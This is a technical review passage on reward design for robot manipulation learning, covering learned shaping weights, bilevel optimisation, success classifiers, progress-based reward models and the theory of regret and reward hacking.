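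A more detailed reward model could also reward the arm for reaching the handle, which happens more often. But until some rollout ends with an open drawer, the outer gradient does not favor rewarding reaching over any other movement. These methods can make better use of successes, but the first successes must come from another source, such as demonstrations, a pretrained policy or a handwritten dense reward.

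### Learning how much to trust a handwritten reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a dense reward that somebody has already written and learn how much weight to give it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $f$ is the handwritten shaping reward, and $z_\phi$ is a neural network that sets the weight on $f$ for each state and action. A weight of 1 leaves the shaping reward as written, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. In the main tests the weights start at 1, so a good shaping reward can guide the policy before the outer gradient is informative. In the hovering example, once the arm had pulled the drawer open a few times, the network could in principle shrink the bonus for being beside the handle until pulling gave more reward than hovering.

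They tried three ways of estimating how the weights affect the policy:

- giving the weight to the policy as an extra input and differentiating with respect to that input;
- differentiating through the latest policy update, as Zheng and colleagues do;
- also carrying forward the effect of earlier updates, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

Most of the tests used a pole balanced on a moving cart. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. A helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction that straightened the pole. In the version with discrete actions, the standard algorithm PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps without shaping and nearly 200 with it, whether the shaping weights were learned or fixed.

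Hu and colleagues then made the shaping reward harmful by subtracting 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Policies that received this reward at full weight performed badly throughout training, and converting it into a potential didn't help. With learned weights and continuous actions, two of the three methods reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, and the third reached 130. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a bonus. When new policies trained with the final weights from the start, they learned faster and performed better in the end than PPO alone.

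Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder to correct. With discrete actions, all three methods for learning the weights reached about 150 steps. This was better than the other ways of using the shaping reward, but worse than the 170 steps PPO reached without it.

Learning was faster with a single adjustable weight for the whole task than with any of the three methods when the shaping reward was uniformly good or uniformly bad. The network was worth its extra complexity only if the shaping reward helped when the pole leaned one way and hurt when it leaned the other. A designer who is unsure only about the overall size of a shaping term may therefore need to learn just one weight.

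These results also depend on frequent feedback. The task reward is zero at almost every step, but an untrained policy drops the pole and receives the −1 in nearly every episode, whereas on the drawer task it receives only zeros.

### Differentiating the result of training

Judging a reward by its effect on the next update can miss benefits that take longer to appear. Suppose the arm sometimes opens the drawer but usually does nothing once it reaches the handle. One update that makes reaching more likely will hardly raise the success rate, but many such updates, followed by practice at pulling, might raise it a lot.

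Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, therefore differentiate the policy at which training settles. Their method, BARFI, combines the task reward $r$ and a handwritten reward $f$ with learned weights and adds a learned term of its own:

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,f(s,a)$$

The inner objective is the return under $r_\phi$, and the outer objective is the return under the task reward alone. The weight on a handwritten reward should therefore fall if that reward trains the wrong behaviour.

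Let $\Delta(\theta, \phi)$ be the average policy update. Once training has settled, $\Delta = 0$. If $\phi$ then changes slightly, $\theta$ has to move just enough to keep $\Delta$ at zero:

$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi} = 0$$

Solving for $d\theta/d\phi$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = -\nabla_\theta J \left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi}$$

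This is *implicit differentiation*. It needs the final policy but not the updates that led to it, so the algorithm doesn't have to store them. For a policy with a million parameters, the matrix $\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$ would have a trillion entries, so BARFI never writes it out. It approximates the product with a short series of matrix-vector products, whose time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters. BARFI also stops the inner training after a fixed number of updates and starts each round from the previous policy, so the condition $\Delta = 0$ holds only approximately.

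The formula still contains $\nabla_\theta J$, which is zero if the trained policy never succeeds. BARFI begins with a warm-up period that uses the handwritten reward at full weight, and a good handwritten reward may produce the first successes.

### Two regularisers

The gradient also vanishes when the reward changes without changing the best policy. In the one-parameter example, any positive $w$ makes it best to pull every time, so raising $w$ from 1 to 2 has no effect on a fully trained policy. Gupta and colleagues solve this by penalising large policy parameters during inner training (or by rewarding randomness). With a penalty of $\theta^2/2$ in the example, the trained arm pulls 56 per cent of the time at $w = 1$ and 62 per cent at $w = 2$. This gives the outer level a nonzero gradient, but the trained policy is no longer the best one for its reward.

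The outer objective has a regulariser of its own. BARFI learns the discount factor $\gamma$ used in inner training and maximises

$$J\big(\theta(\phi, \gamma)\big) - \lambda\gamma$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a low $\gamma$, the policy cares mostly about the next few rewards. It can still perform well on the full task only if those rewards already indicate the right action. The penalty therefore favours informative rewards, which is a stricter requirement than density. A reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense, but it doesn't show the arm where to go.

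### Results with misleading rewards

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the handwritten reward and with a potential-style version of it. On CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the helpful reward paid for copying a good policy and the misleading one for copying a bad policy. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the second reward paid for speed, which is only partly useful. The best possible scores are 500 and about 1:

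| Method | CartPole, helpful | CartPole, misleading | MountainCar, helpful | MountainCar, partly useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style version | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases, though it was slightly worse than simple addition when the CartPole reward was helpful. The proof by Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend only on the state, and here the potential also depended on the action, so the results in the last row don't contradict it. With a bonus $b$, two good actions in a row earned $\gamma b - b$, which is negative, so the formula could discourage the behaviour it was supposed to reward.

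Gupta and colleagues prove that adding a true potential-based shaping reward leaves the expected update of a standard policy gradient method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A learned reward can change the expected update, which can speed up learning or push the policy toward the wrong behavior.

In a small grid world, the agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and 50 each time it entered the central square. This reward encourages the agent to circle the centre forever, like the arm that hovers beside the handle. BARFI learned a weight that penalised entering the centre, and the agent went to the goal. On a simulated running robot, all the methods learned with the usual penalty for effort. With four times the penalty, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every inner update made progress. The variant needed more memory and computation as the number of updates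 grew.

### What the convergence proofs cover

*Bilevel* methods usually come with proofs only when the inner problem has a convenient shape, and reinforcement learning does not. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, get round this by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the inner objective. The best policy is then unique and has a known formula, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return. Differentiating that formula gives

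$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big[\nabla_\phi Q^*(s,a) - \nabla_\phi V^*(s)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the size of the randomness bonus, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after action $a$, and $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from the state, both including later bonuses. A change in the reward makes an action more likely if it raises the return after that action by more than it raises the return from the state as a whole. The calculation needs no second derivatives.

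Yang and colleagues prove that the number of outer updates needed to reduce the solution's error to $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$ without sampling noise and as about $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ when the method learns from samples. Their proofs assume finite sets of states and actions, which a robot with continuous joint angles and camera images doesn't have.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the approach to continuous states and actions and reduce the number of samples needed to about $\epsilon^{-2}$. Making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples, compared with about 3,200 times under the earlier result. Their outer objective uses preferences between pairs of rollouts, not success counts. They also assume that the policy network can come close to the ideal random policy, and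 any shortfall leaves an error in the gradient. A large network may come close enough, but this is hard to check for a robot because the ideal policy is unknown.

Other proofs assume conditions that neural networks break. According to Saxena and colleagues, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and others handles continuous spaces but assumes that the inner problem has a single best solution. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer changes a network's parameters without changing the policy, so a deep policy has many equally good solutions. All these analyses also depend on how the *best* policy changes with the reward, but a robot trained on a limited budget may be far from its best policy.

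Even where the assumptions hold, the outer problem can have many local optima and flat regions, so a near-zero gradient doesn't mean the method has found the best reward. When success is sparse, for example, if the current reward trains the arm to stay away from the drawer handle, the outer gradient is close to zero, and the algorithm can meet its convergence test without the arm ever opening the drawer.

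### No evidence yet from manipulation

Sorg et al., Zheng et al., Hu et al. and Gupta et al. did not experiment with manipulation tasks or physical robots. The closest task to manipulation was Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that Sorg et al. trained to swing its tip above a certain height. The arm has no gripper and doesn't touch any objects. Yang et al. tested their methods on a synthetic problem, Atari games and physics simulations.

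The amount of practice looks manageable. Zheng and colleagues trained each simulated body for a million steps, which would take the drawer arm about 14 hours of continuous motion. That is far less practice than a search with hundreds of training runs would need, although the drawer might need much more than their tasks did. Each step also takes more computation because, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, differentiating through learning adds another level of optimisation.

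A pretrained robot policy that sometimes succeeds would give the outer level the successes it needs. But Li and colleagues showed that such a policy can also learn directly from the binary reward. A learned reward would justify its added complexity only if it worked as well with fewer rollouts, and none of these papers compares the two on a manipulation task.

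## Training a reward model on success labels and task progress

Eureka and BARFI evaluate a reward by the policy it trains, so each evaluation requires some policy training. A neural network can instead be fitted to success labels on recorded rollouts before policy training starts. Its scores then serve as the reward.

### Turning a success label into a reward

The simplest such network is a success classifier. It takes a camera image $s$ and outputs $p(s)$, its estimate of the probability that the image shows a finished task. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

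$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n \big[y_n \log p(s_n) + (1 - y_n)\log(1 - p(s_n))\big]$$

where $y_n$ is 1 if image $n$ shows a success and 0 if it shows a failure. Confident mistakes raise the loss most. Giving a real success a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, while giving it 0.9 adds only 0.1.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Avi Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses $\log p(s)$ as the reward. (The reward design problem came from a different Singh, Satinder Singh, and his group.) Giving the policy 1 whenever $p(s)$ passes a threshold would make the reward sparse again. Suppose a classifier gives a shut drawer a probability of 0.001, a slightly open one 0.02 and a fully open one 0.95. The log rewards are then −6.9, −3.9 and −0.05, so the arm gets a clear signal for opening the drawer the first few centimetres, even though the classifier rates both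 the shut and slightly open drawer as failures.

This works only if the probability rises gradually, but neural networks often switch abruptly from one label to the other. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by training it on blended images with blended labels. An image that blends 70 per cent shut drawer with 30 per cent open drawer, for example, has the label 0.3.

Adding up $\log p(s)$ over a rollout rewards the arm for being in a successful state at every step, but a designer may only want success to happen once. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, derive a different objective for that case:

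$$Q_t = \log\big[p_t + (1 - p_t)\,e^{Q_{t+1}}\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the success probability at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is the log-probability of at least one success from step $t$ onwards, ignoring randomness in the environment. Both objectives were tested with handwritten probabilities on a simulated runner that had to reach a target. The runner's average distance from the target was about the same for both, but its closest approach was 0.97 with the at-least-once objective and 2.01 with the other.

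### Why a fixed classifier is easy to fool

During training, a policy puts the robot in postures absent from the classifier's training data, and it learns to repeat any that the classifier scores too highly. Singh and colleagues note that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its failure examples cover the whole range of states, and nobody can collect such a set in advance.

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, runs the policy and trains the classifier to distinguish the states it reaches, which are treated as failures, from a set of known successes. It then updates the policy using the new scores and repeats the process. If the arm finds an odd posture that scores highly, that posture becomes a failure example in the next round and its score falls.

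A plain classifier would run into trouble once the policy began to succeed, because its successes would also count as failures. VICE therefore gives the classifier a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that an example came from the known successes rather than the policy, and $f$ is the learned score. When the policy's states look just like the successes, $D$ falls to one half. But $f$ can stay high if the policy also gives its action a high probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. At convergence, $f$ equals the log-probability of success.

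Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy, and with a reward of 1 for being in the goal region. They measured the final distance from the goal in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a point 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
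| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the crawling robot hardly got closer to its goal. VICE did better than even the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because its scores gave graded feedback. On the pushing task, it came close to a handwritten reward that used the cylinder's exact position. But it needed 10,000 success images for that task, and its learning algorithm required millions of practice steps.

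### Asking a person for labels

Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements enough to train a physical arm. They switched to a learning algorithm that reuses old data and had a person label a few images during training. At fixed intervals, the program selects the image with the highest success score from those collected since the last query, and the person labels whether it shows a success.

Active learning methods, which choose which examples to label, often select the images a classifier is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that selecting the highest-scoring images worked better. The policy exploits failures that the classifier scores as successes, and these false positives will be among the highest-scoring images.

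Their robot learned three tasks from 84-by-84-pixel images, starting with 80 images of success for each. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, with 25 to 75 queries. The success rates below come from 10 trials each:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
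| Put a book in a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the cloth task, a handwritten reward for moving the gripper to its final position led the gripper to go there in a straight line, without draping the cloth. In the bookshelf task, the shelf had several empty slots, and the policy usually chose the nearest. A reward for matching a single target photograph would have made it use the same slot every time.

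The gap between 0 and 100 per cent on all three tasks is too large to be due to chance in the evaluation, even with only ten trials. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later used VICE as the reward in a complete system for training physical robots. In this system, a second controller deliberately disturbs the scene during training so that the robot visits a wider range of states.

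### Predicting progress

A success label describes only the end of a rollout. Progress models estimate how far along the task is at each step. The easiest source for that estimate is elapsed time, because later images in a successful demonstration are usually closer to the goal.

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, trained such a model for inserting a peg into a hole and a USB plug into its socket. A network $h$ turns camera images and force readings into a list of numbers, and the reward is

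$$R(s_t) = 1 - \frac{\text{dist}\big(h(s_t), h(s_{\text{goal}})\big)}{\text{dist}\big(h(s_0), h(s_{\text{goal}})\big)}$$

This is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. Wu and colleagues trained $h$ on pairs of states to make the distances reflect progress. For two states more than four steps apart, the loss is zero only if the later state is closer to the goal by at least 0.04 per step between them. States within four steps of each other should have nearly the same distance.

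One demonstration contains too few states for this, so they generated more by working backwards. Starting with the peg in the hole, they tried 500 random actions, kept the result closest to the previous moment in the demonstration, and repeated until the peg was back at its starting height. Each state's position in this sequence gave its time label. They report that policies learned faster and performed better with the learned reward than with the alternatives. All their experiments were in simulation, where trying 500 actions from the same state is easy.

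Time is a poor measure of progress if the demonstrator pauses or if the best way to finish involves going back a step. Wu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where progress only goes up. Using the progress score as the reward at every step can also recreate the hovering problem, where the arm holds the peg just outside the hole.

### Learning value from whole episodes

Failed rollouts have no natural time label, because nobody knows how far they were from success. Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, gets around this by predicting the outcome of the whole episode. With its reward of −1 per step and a penalty $C$ for failure, the value of a state is

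$$V(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\text{steps left}] - C \times P(\text{failure})$$

Suppose $C$ is 500. If an arm with its fingers hooked behind the handle usually has 60 steps left and fails 10 per cent of the time, the state's value is −110. If an arm pressing against the drawer front has 150 steps left and fails 70 per cent of the time, the value is −500.

A value function can also show which actions were better than usual. The quantity $-1 + V(s') - V(s)$ is zero when a step brings the robot one step closer to finishing, and positive when it brings the robot more than one step closer. It has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward, with the learned value as the potential.

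The values depend on the policies that produced the recordings. If those policies nearly always failed at a certain grasp, states leading to it get low values, even if a better policy could succeed. The estimates must therefore be updated with new episodes as the policy improves.

### General-purpose reward models and the shortage of failures

A classifier trained on photographs of one bookshelf does not work for a drawer. Three reward models are instead meant to score many manipulation tasks, given a video and a written instruction: *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) and *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). All three are fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model.

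The main difficulty is that public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues drew on a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and turned successes into failures or partial successes by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". This reverses hindsight replay, which relabels failures as successes. They also cut successful videos short and added real policy rollouts that people had scored. After a second model rejected examples with doubtful labels, 45,072 scored examples remained for training.

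Liang and colleagues collected more than a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures that had no progress label. They paired these failures with successes at the same task, so the model could learn which video was better without anyone deciding how far the failure got. They also made pairs from videos of different tasks and from videos that partly run backwards, where, for example, an opening drawer starts to close again.

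Fang and colleagues object that edited videos of successes never show a missed grasp or a dropped object. They produced such failures in a simulator. They shifted the target so that the gripper closed on air, and switched off the planner's collision avoidance to cause collisions. Other rollouts include drops, shaky movements and recoveries. Because the simulator tracks each phase of the task, it can label every step automatically. If the robot drops an object, the score rises until the drop and then declines. With data from three other sources, the dataset has 26,579 episodes.

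### What the three models predict

RoboReward scores a whole episode from 1 to 5, where 1 means no relevant change, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means the task is complete. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true success signal, whether the score was continuous or had five levels. Policies trained on a learned binary reward did much worse. One possible reason is that misjudging an episode changes a five-level score by only a level or two but flips a binary reward.

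Robometer has three outputs, and its training loss is the sum of their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The progress target for frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames is $t/T$, and the model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1. The preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} = -\log \sigma(z) \text{ if the first video is better, and } -\log(1 - \sigma(z)) \text{ otherwise,}$$

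where $z$ is the model's output for a pair of videos and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability. The third output predicts for each frame whether the task is complete. The model receives eight frames from every video in training, so it can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

DenseReward takes the current frame and two earlier ones as input. It classifies the current status, such as success or a particular kind of failure, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1.

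### Accuracy on recorded rollouts

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose labels people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.665 levels. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, was close behind at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. Accuracy varied between datasets, and RoboReward's error was 1.394 on one with a two-armed robot.

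Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450 on the full benchmark, which contains failures made in the same way. But it made little difference on the benchmark's real policy rollouts, where the error was 0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without them. The model had already been trained on real failures from that kind of robot, so the artificial ones may still help with other robots, but this test doesn't show it.

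Robometer's results show why a progress model needs failures. Liang and colleagues used 976 new rollouts from three institutions and measured two things. The first was how closely the scores rose with time in successful videos, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The second was a ranking score (Kendall's tau), which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

| Training | Correlation with time in successes | Ranking of failures, partial successes and successes |
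|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column barely changes, while the ranking score doubles. A model can therefore track the progress of successful rollouts almost perfectly and still be bad at telling them from failures. Robometer's ranking score of 0.64 means that, without ties, it puts 82 per cent of pairs in the right order. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50, or 75 per cent. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its advantage over that model came from its larger dataset.

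Fang and colleagues report the opposite order for the two older models. On their test set, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.081 for DenseReward, 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.366 for Robometer. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had an error of 0.289, so Robometer did worse than the model it started from. But the correct answers in this test follow DenseReward's labelling rules, such as how quickly the score declines after a drop. A model that ranks every rollout correctly could still have a large error if it scores events differently from those rules. DenseReward's error on the real-robot recordings was 0.259, about three times its overall error.

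### The effect on trained policies

All three groups then trained policies on physical arms. They used the same learning algorithm, DSRL, which leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The results come from 20 trials per policy for RoboReward and Robometer, and 10 for DenseReward:

| Task and reward model | Starting policy | Trained on a true success signal | Trained on the learned reward |
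|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel (RoboReward) | 5% | 75% | 50% |
| Open a drawer (RoboReward) | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| One-stage task (Robometer) | 20% | – | 85% |
| Two-stage task (Robometer) | 20% | – | 70% |
| Stack cups (DenseReward and success signal) | low | 60% | 80% |
| Put a ball in a basket (DenseReward and success signal) | low | 40% | 70% |

RoboReward replaced a person who labelled each episode. Its results were close to the person's on the drawer task, with a difference of two trials out of 20, but not on the pick-and-place task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is less accurate than RoboReward, raised success to only 10 per cent on the pick-and-place task and 45 per cent on the drawer task.

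Liang and colleagues also trained policies with RoboReward, and these policies reached 55 per cent on the one-stage task and stayed at 20 per cent on the two-stage one. They used RoboReward's scores as feedback during each episode and to decide when to end it, although Lee and colleagues had trained the model to judge finished episodes. The comparison therefore shows that Robometer is better suited to giving feedback at every step, but it doesn't test RoboReward for its intended use.

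DenseReward added feedback to a true success signal. At each decision before success, the reward was

$$r_t = -1 + \text{progress score}$$

This avoids the hovering problem. An arm that waits beside the handle at a score of 0.9 loses 0.1 each time it is scored, so it does better by finishing the task. Waiting would avoid this penalty only if the model wrongly gave it a full score. Policies trained with DenseReward succeeded in 15 of 20 trials across the two tasks, compared with 10 of 20 for those trained without it. This difference could well be due to chance.

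In simulation, policies can learn with less practice from dense learned rewards than from a sparse, success-only reward. Liang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on two LIBERO tasks where the sparse reward alone eventually works. With a version of Robometer trained on other LIBERO tasks, the policies needed between a quarter and half as much practice as with the sparse reward. Fang and colleagues had a weaker result when they fine-tuned a pretrained policy on LIBERO. They describe the results with DenseReward as competitive with or better than those from the sparse reward alone.

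Robometer also helped policies learn from fixed recordings of mixed quality, with 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative on two tasks. It worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest that Liang and colleagues tried. This fits the premise behind BARFI's penalty on $\gamma$, that a policy can look less far ahead when the reward already indicates the right action.

### A formula fitted to five demonstrations

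Large video models may score the same action differently if the camera moves or an object, such as a drawer, is a different colour. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) instead scores progress with a short program fitted to five demonstrations of one task. A vision system tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and expresses their positions relative to the object. A language model writes the program, which turns these positions into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes its thresholds and weights to fit the demonstrations. The language model then revises the program. Unlike Eureka, the method doesn't train policies during this search or need the simulator's hidden data.

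The program serves as a potential in the sense of Ng and colleagues, so it gives guidance without changing which policy is best. Xu and colleagues point out a drawback of plain potentials: an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same return as one that never lifted it, because both end in a state with low potential. They therefore add milestones that preserve credit for partial progress. This must change the ranking among failed rollouts, which a plain potential does not change, but they state that the best policy stays the same.

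They report that the fitted programs ranked rollouts better than other reward models on eight simulated tasks and three on a physical arm (inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb), and sped up policy learning. The same programs also worked with new positions, camera angles and objects. Their claim that the guarantee eliminates reward hacking is too strong, because the guarantee compares the shaped reward with the success signal, and the best policy can still exploit any false positives in that signal. Errors in tracking the points can also mislead the policy during training.

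### What the labels leave unchecked

Tests on labelled recordings don't include rollouts from the policy that the reward model will train. Lee and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policies it trained. But they compared checkpoints of a single network, on three simulated tasks. The correlation suggests that more training on labels helps, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy can be used to choose between reward models with different weaknesses.

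VICE and the queries in Singh and colleagues' experiments partly address this problem, because the classifier keeps learning from states the policy reaches. Lee and colleagues kept their reward model fixed while the policy trained, as did Liang and colleagues. A fixed model is more convenient, but it relies on the original data to cover the new policy's failures. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may misjudge rare failures, and that it can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effects are visible.

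In these experiments, DSRL probably makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour learned from demonstrations. A method that changes the whole policy has more freedom to exploit them. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a whole policy on Robometer's rewards to open the middle of several drawers. The policy opened the wrong drawer more often, even though Robometer had separated successes from failures well on the starting policy's rollouts.

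## Why an accurate reward model can still train a bad policy

Luo and colleagues checked Robometer's accuracy on rollouts from the starting policy. Training then changed the mix of rollouts, and a reward model that is accurate on average over the old mix can be very inaccurate on the new one.

### Low error, high regret

*Regret* is how much true return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose a robot is learning to open a drawer, and its gripper blocks the camera in 1 of every 1,000 recorded rollouts. The reward model scores those rollouts 1 when the correct score is 0. If it scores everything else correctly, its average error is only 0.001. But a policy that learns to block the camera every time gets a perfect learned score without ever opening the drawer, so its regret equals the best policy's entire true return.

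If no rollout is more than $K$ times as common under the trained policy as in the recordings, the average error on the policy's rollouts is at most $K$ times the average error on the recordings. Here $K$ is 1,000, so the average error on the policy's rollouts could be as high as 1. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) for the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

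Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove a bound on regret that contains the same factor. They first needed a measure of error that ignores harmless differences, such as a doubled reward or an added potential term. Their measure, the EPIC distance, converts each reward to a standard form that potential-based shaping can't affect:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

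The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the standard forms of two rewards, over a chosen collection of transitions (steps from one state to the next):

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

*STARC* (2023), a more general framework for comparing rewards, explains that two rewards have a distance of 0 if they differ only by potential-based shaping and positive scaling. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the plain correlation between two rewards is enough to compute the distance when both depend only on the state the robot reaches. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

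Gleave and colleagues' theorem says that training perfectly on a learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$ costs at most

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat R)$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ now covers two policies, the best one for each reward, and compares their transitions with the chosen collection. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is already 1,600, so the bound is too loose to certify a robot's reward unless the distance is minuscule. If either policy makes a transition that is missing from the collection, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

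They tested the distance on a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. One reward, "Mirage", was a deliberate trap. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which paid more than the goal did. They compared it with two learned rewards, using transitions from a policy moving at random, from an expert and from a mixture of the two:

| Reward | Distance on random moves | Distance on expert moves | Distance on the mixture | True return after training |
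|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage seemed better than both learned rewards when tested on random or expert moves alone. Testing on a mixture of the two revealed its weakness, because the mixed policy often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

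Two other rewards came from an adversarial method that, like VICE, trains the reward and a policy together. The policies trained this way did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. When Gleave and colleagues froze the rewards and trained new policies from scratch, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently accurate only on transitions the first policies had produced.

### Hackable rewards

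Better data can lower a reward model's error, but some error will remain. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an imperfect reward, or *proxy*, is still safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

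Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their main theorem covers all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Among these policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) The same result holds when considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

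A reward model that never conflicts with the true reward on policies that always act the same way can still misrank policies that act randomly. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for opening the middle drawer, 0.5 for opening the upper one by mistake and 0 for doing nothing, while the true reward counts only the middle drawer. For three policies that each always do one of these things, the two rewards never put any two of them in opposite orders. A fourth policy opens the middle drawer 40 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 0.4 on both rewards. The policy that always opens the upper drawer averages 0.5 under the reward model and 0 under the true reward, so the reward model ranks it above the fourth policy even though it never succeeds.

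The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Return is therefore linear in these frequencies, and each reward function has a fixed direction in which return increases fastest. If these directions differ even slightly for the two rewards, some change in policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other.

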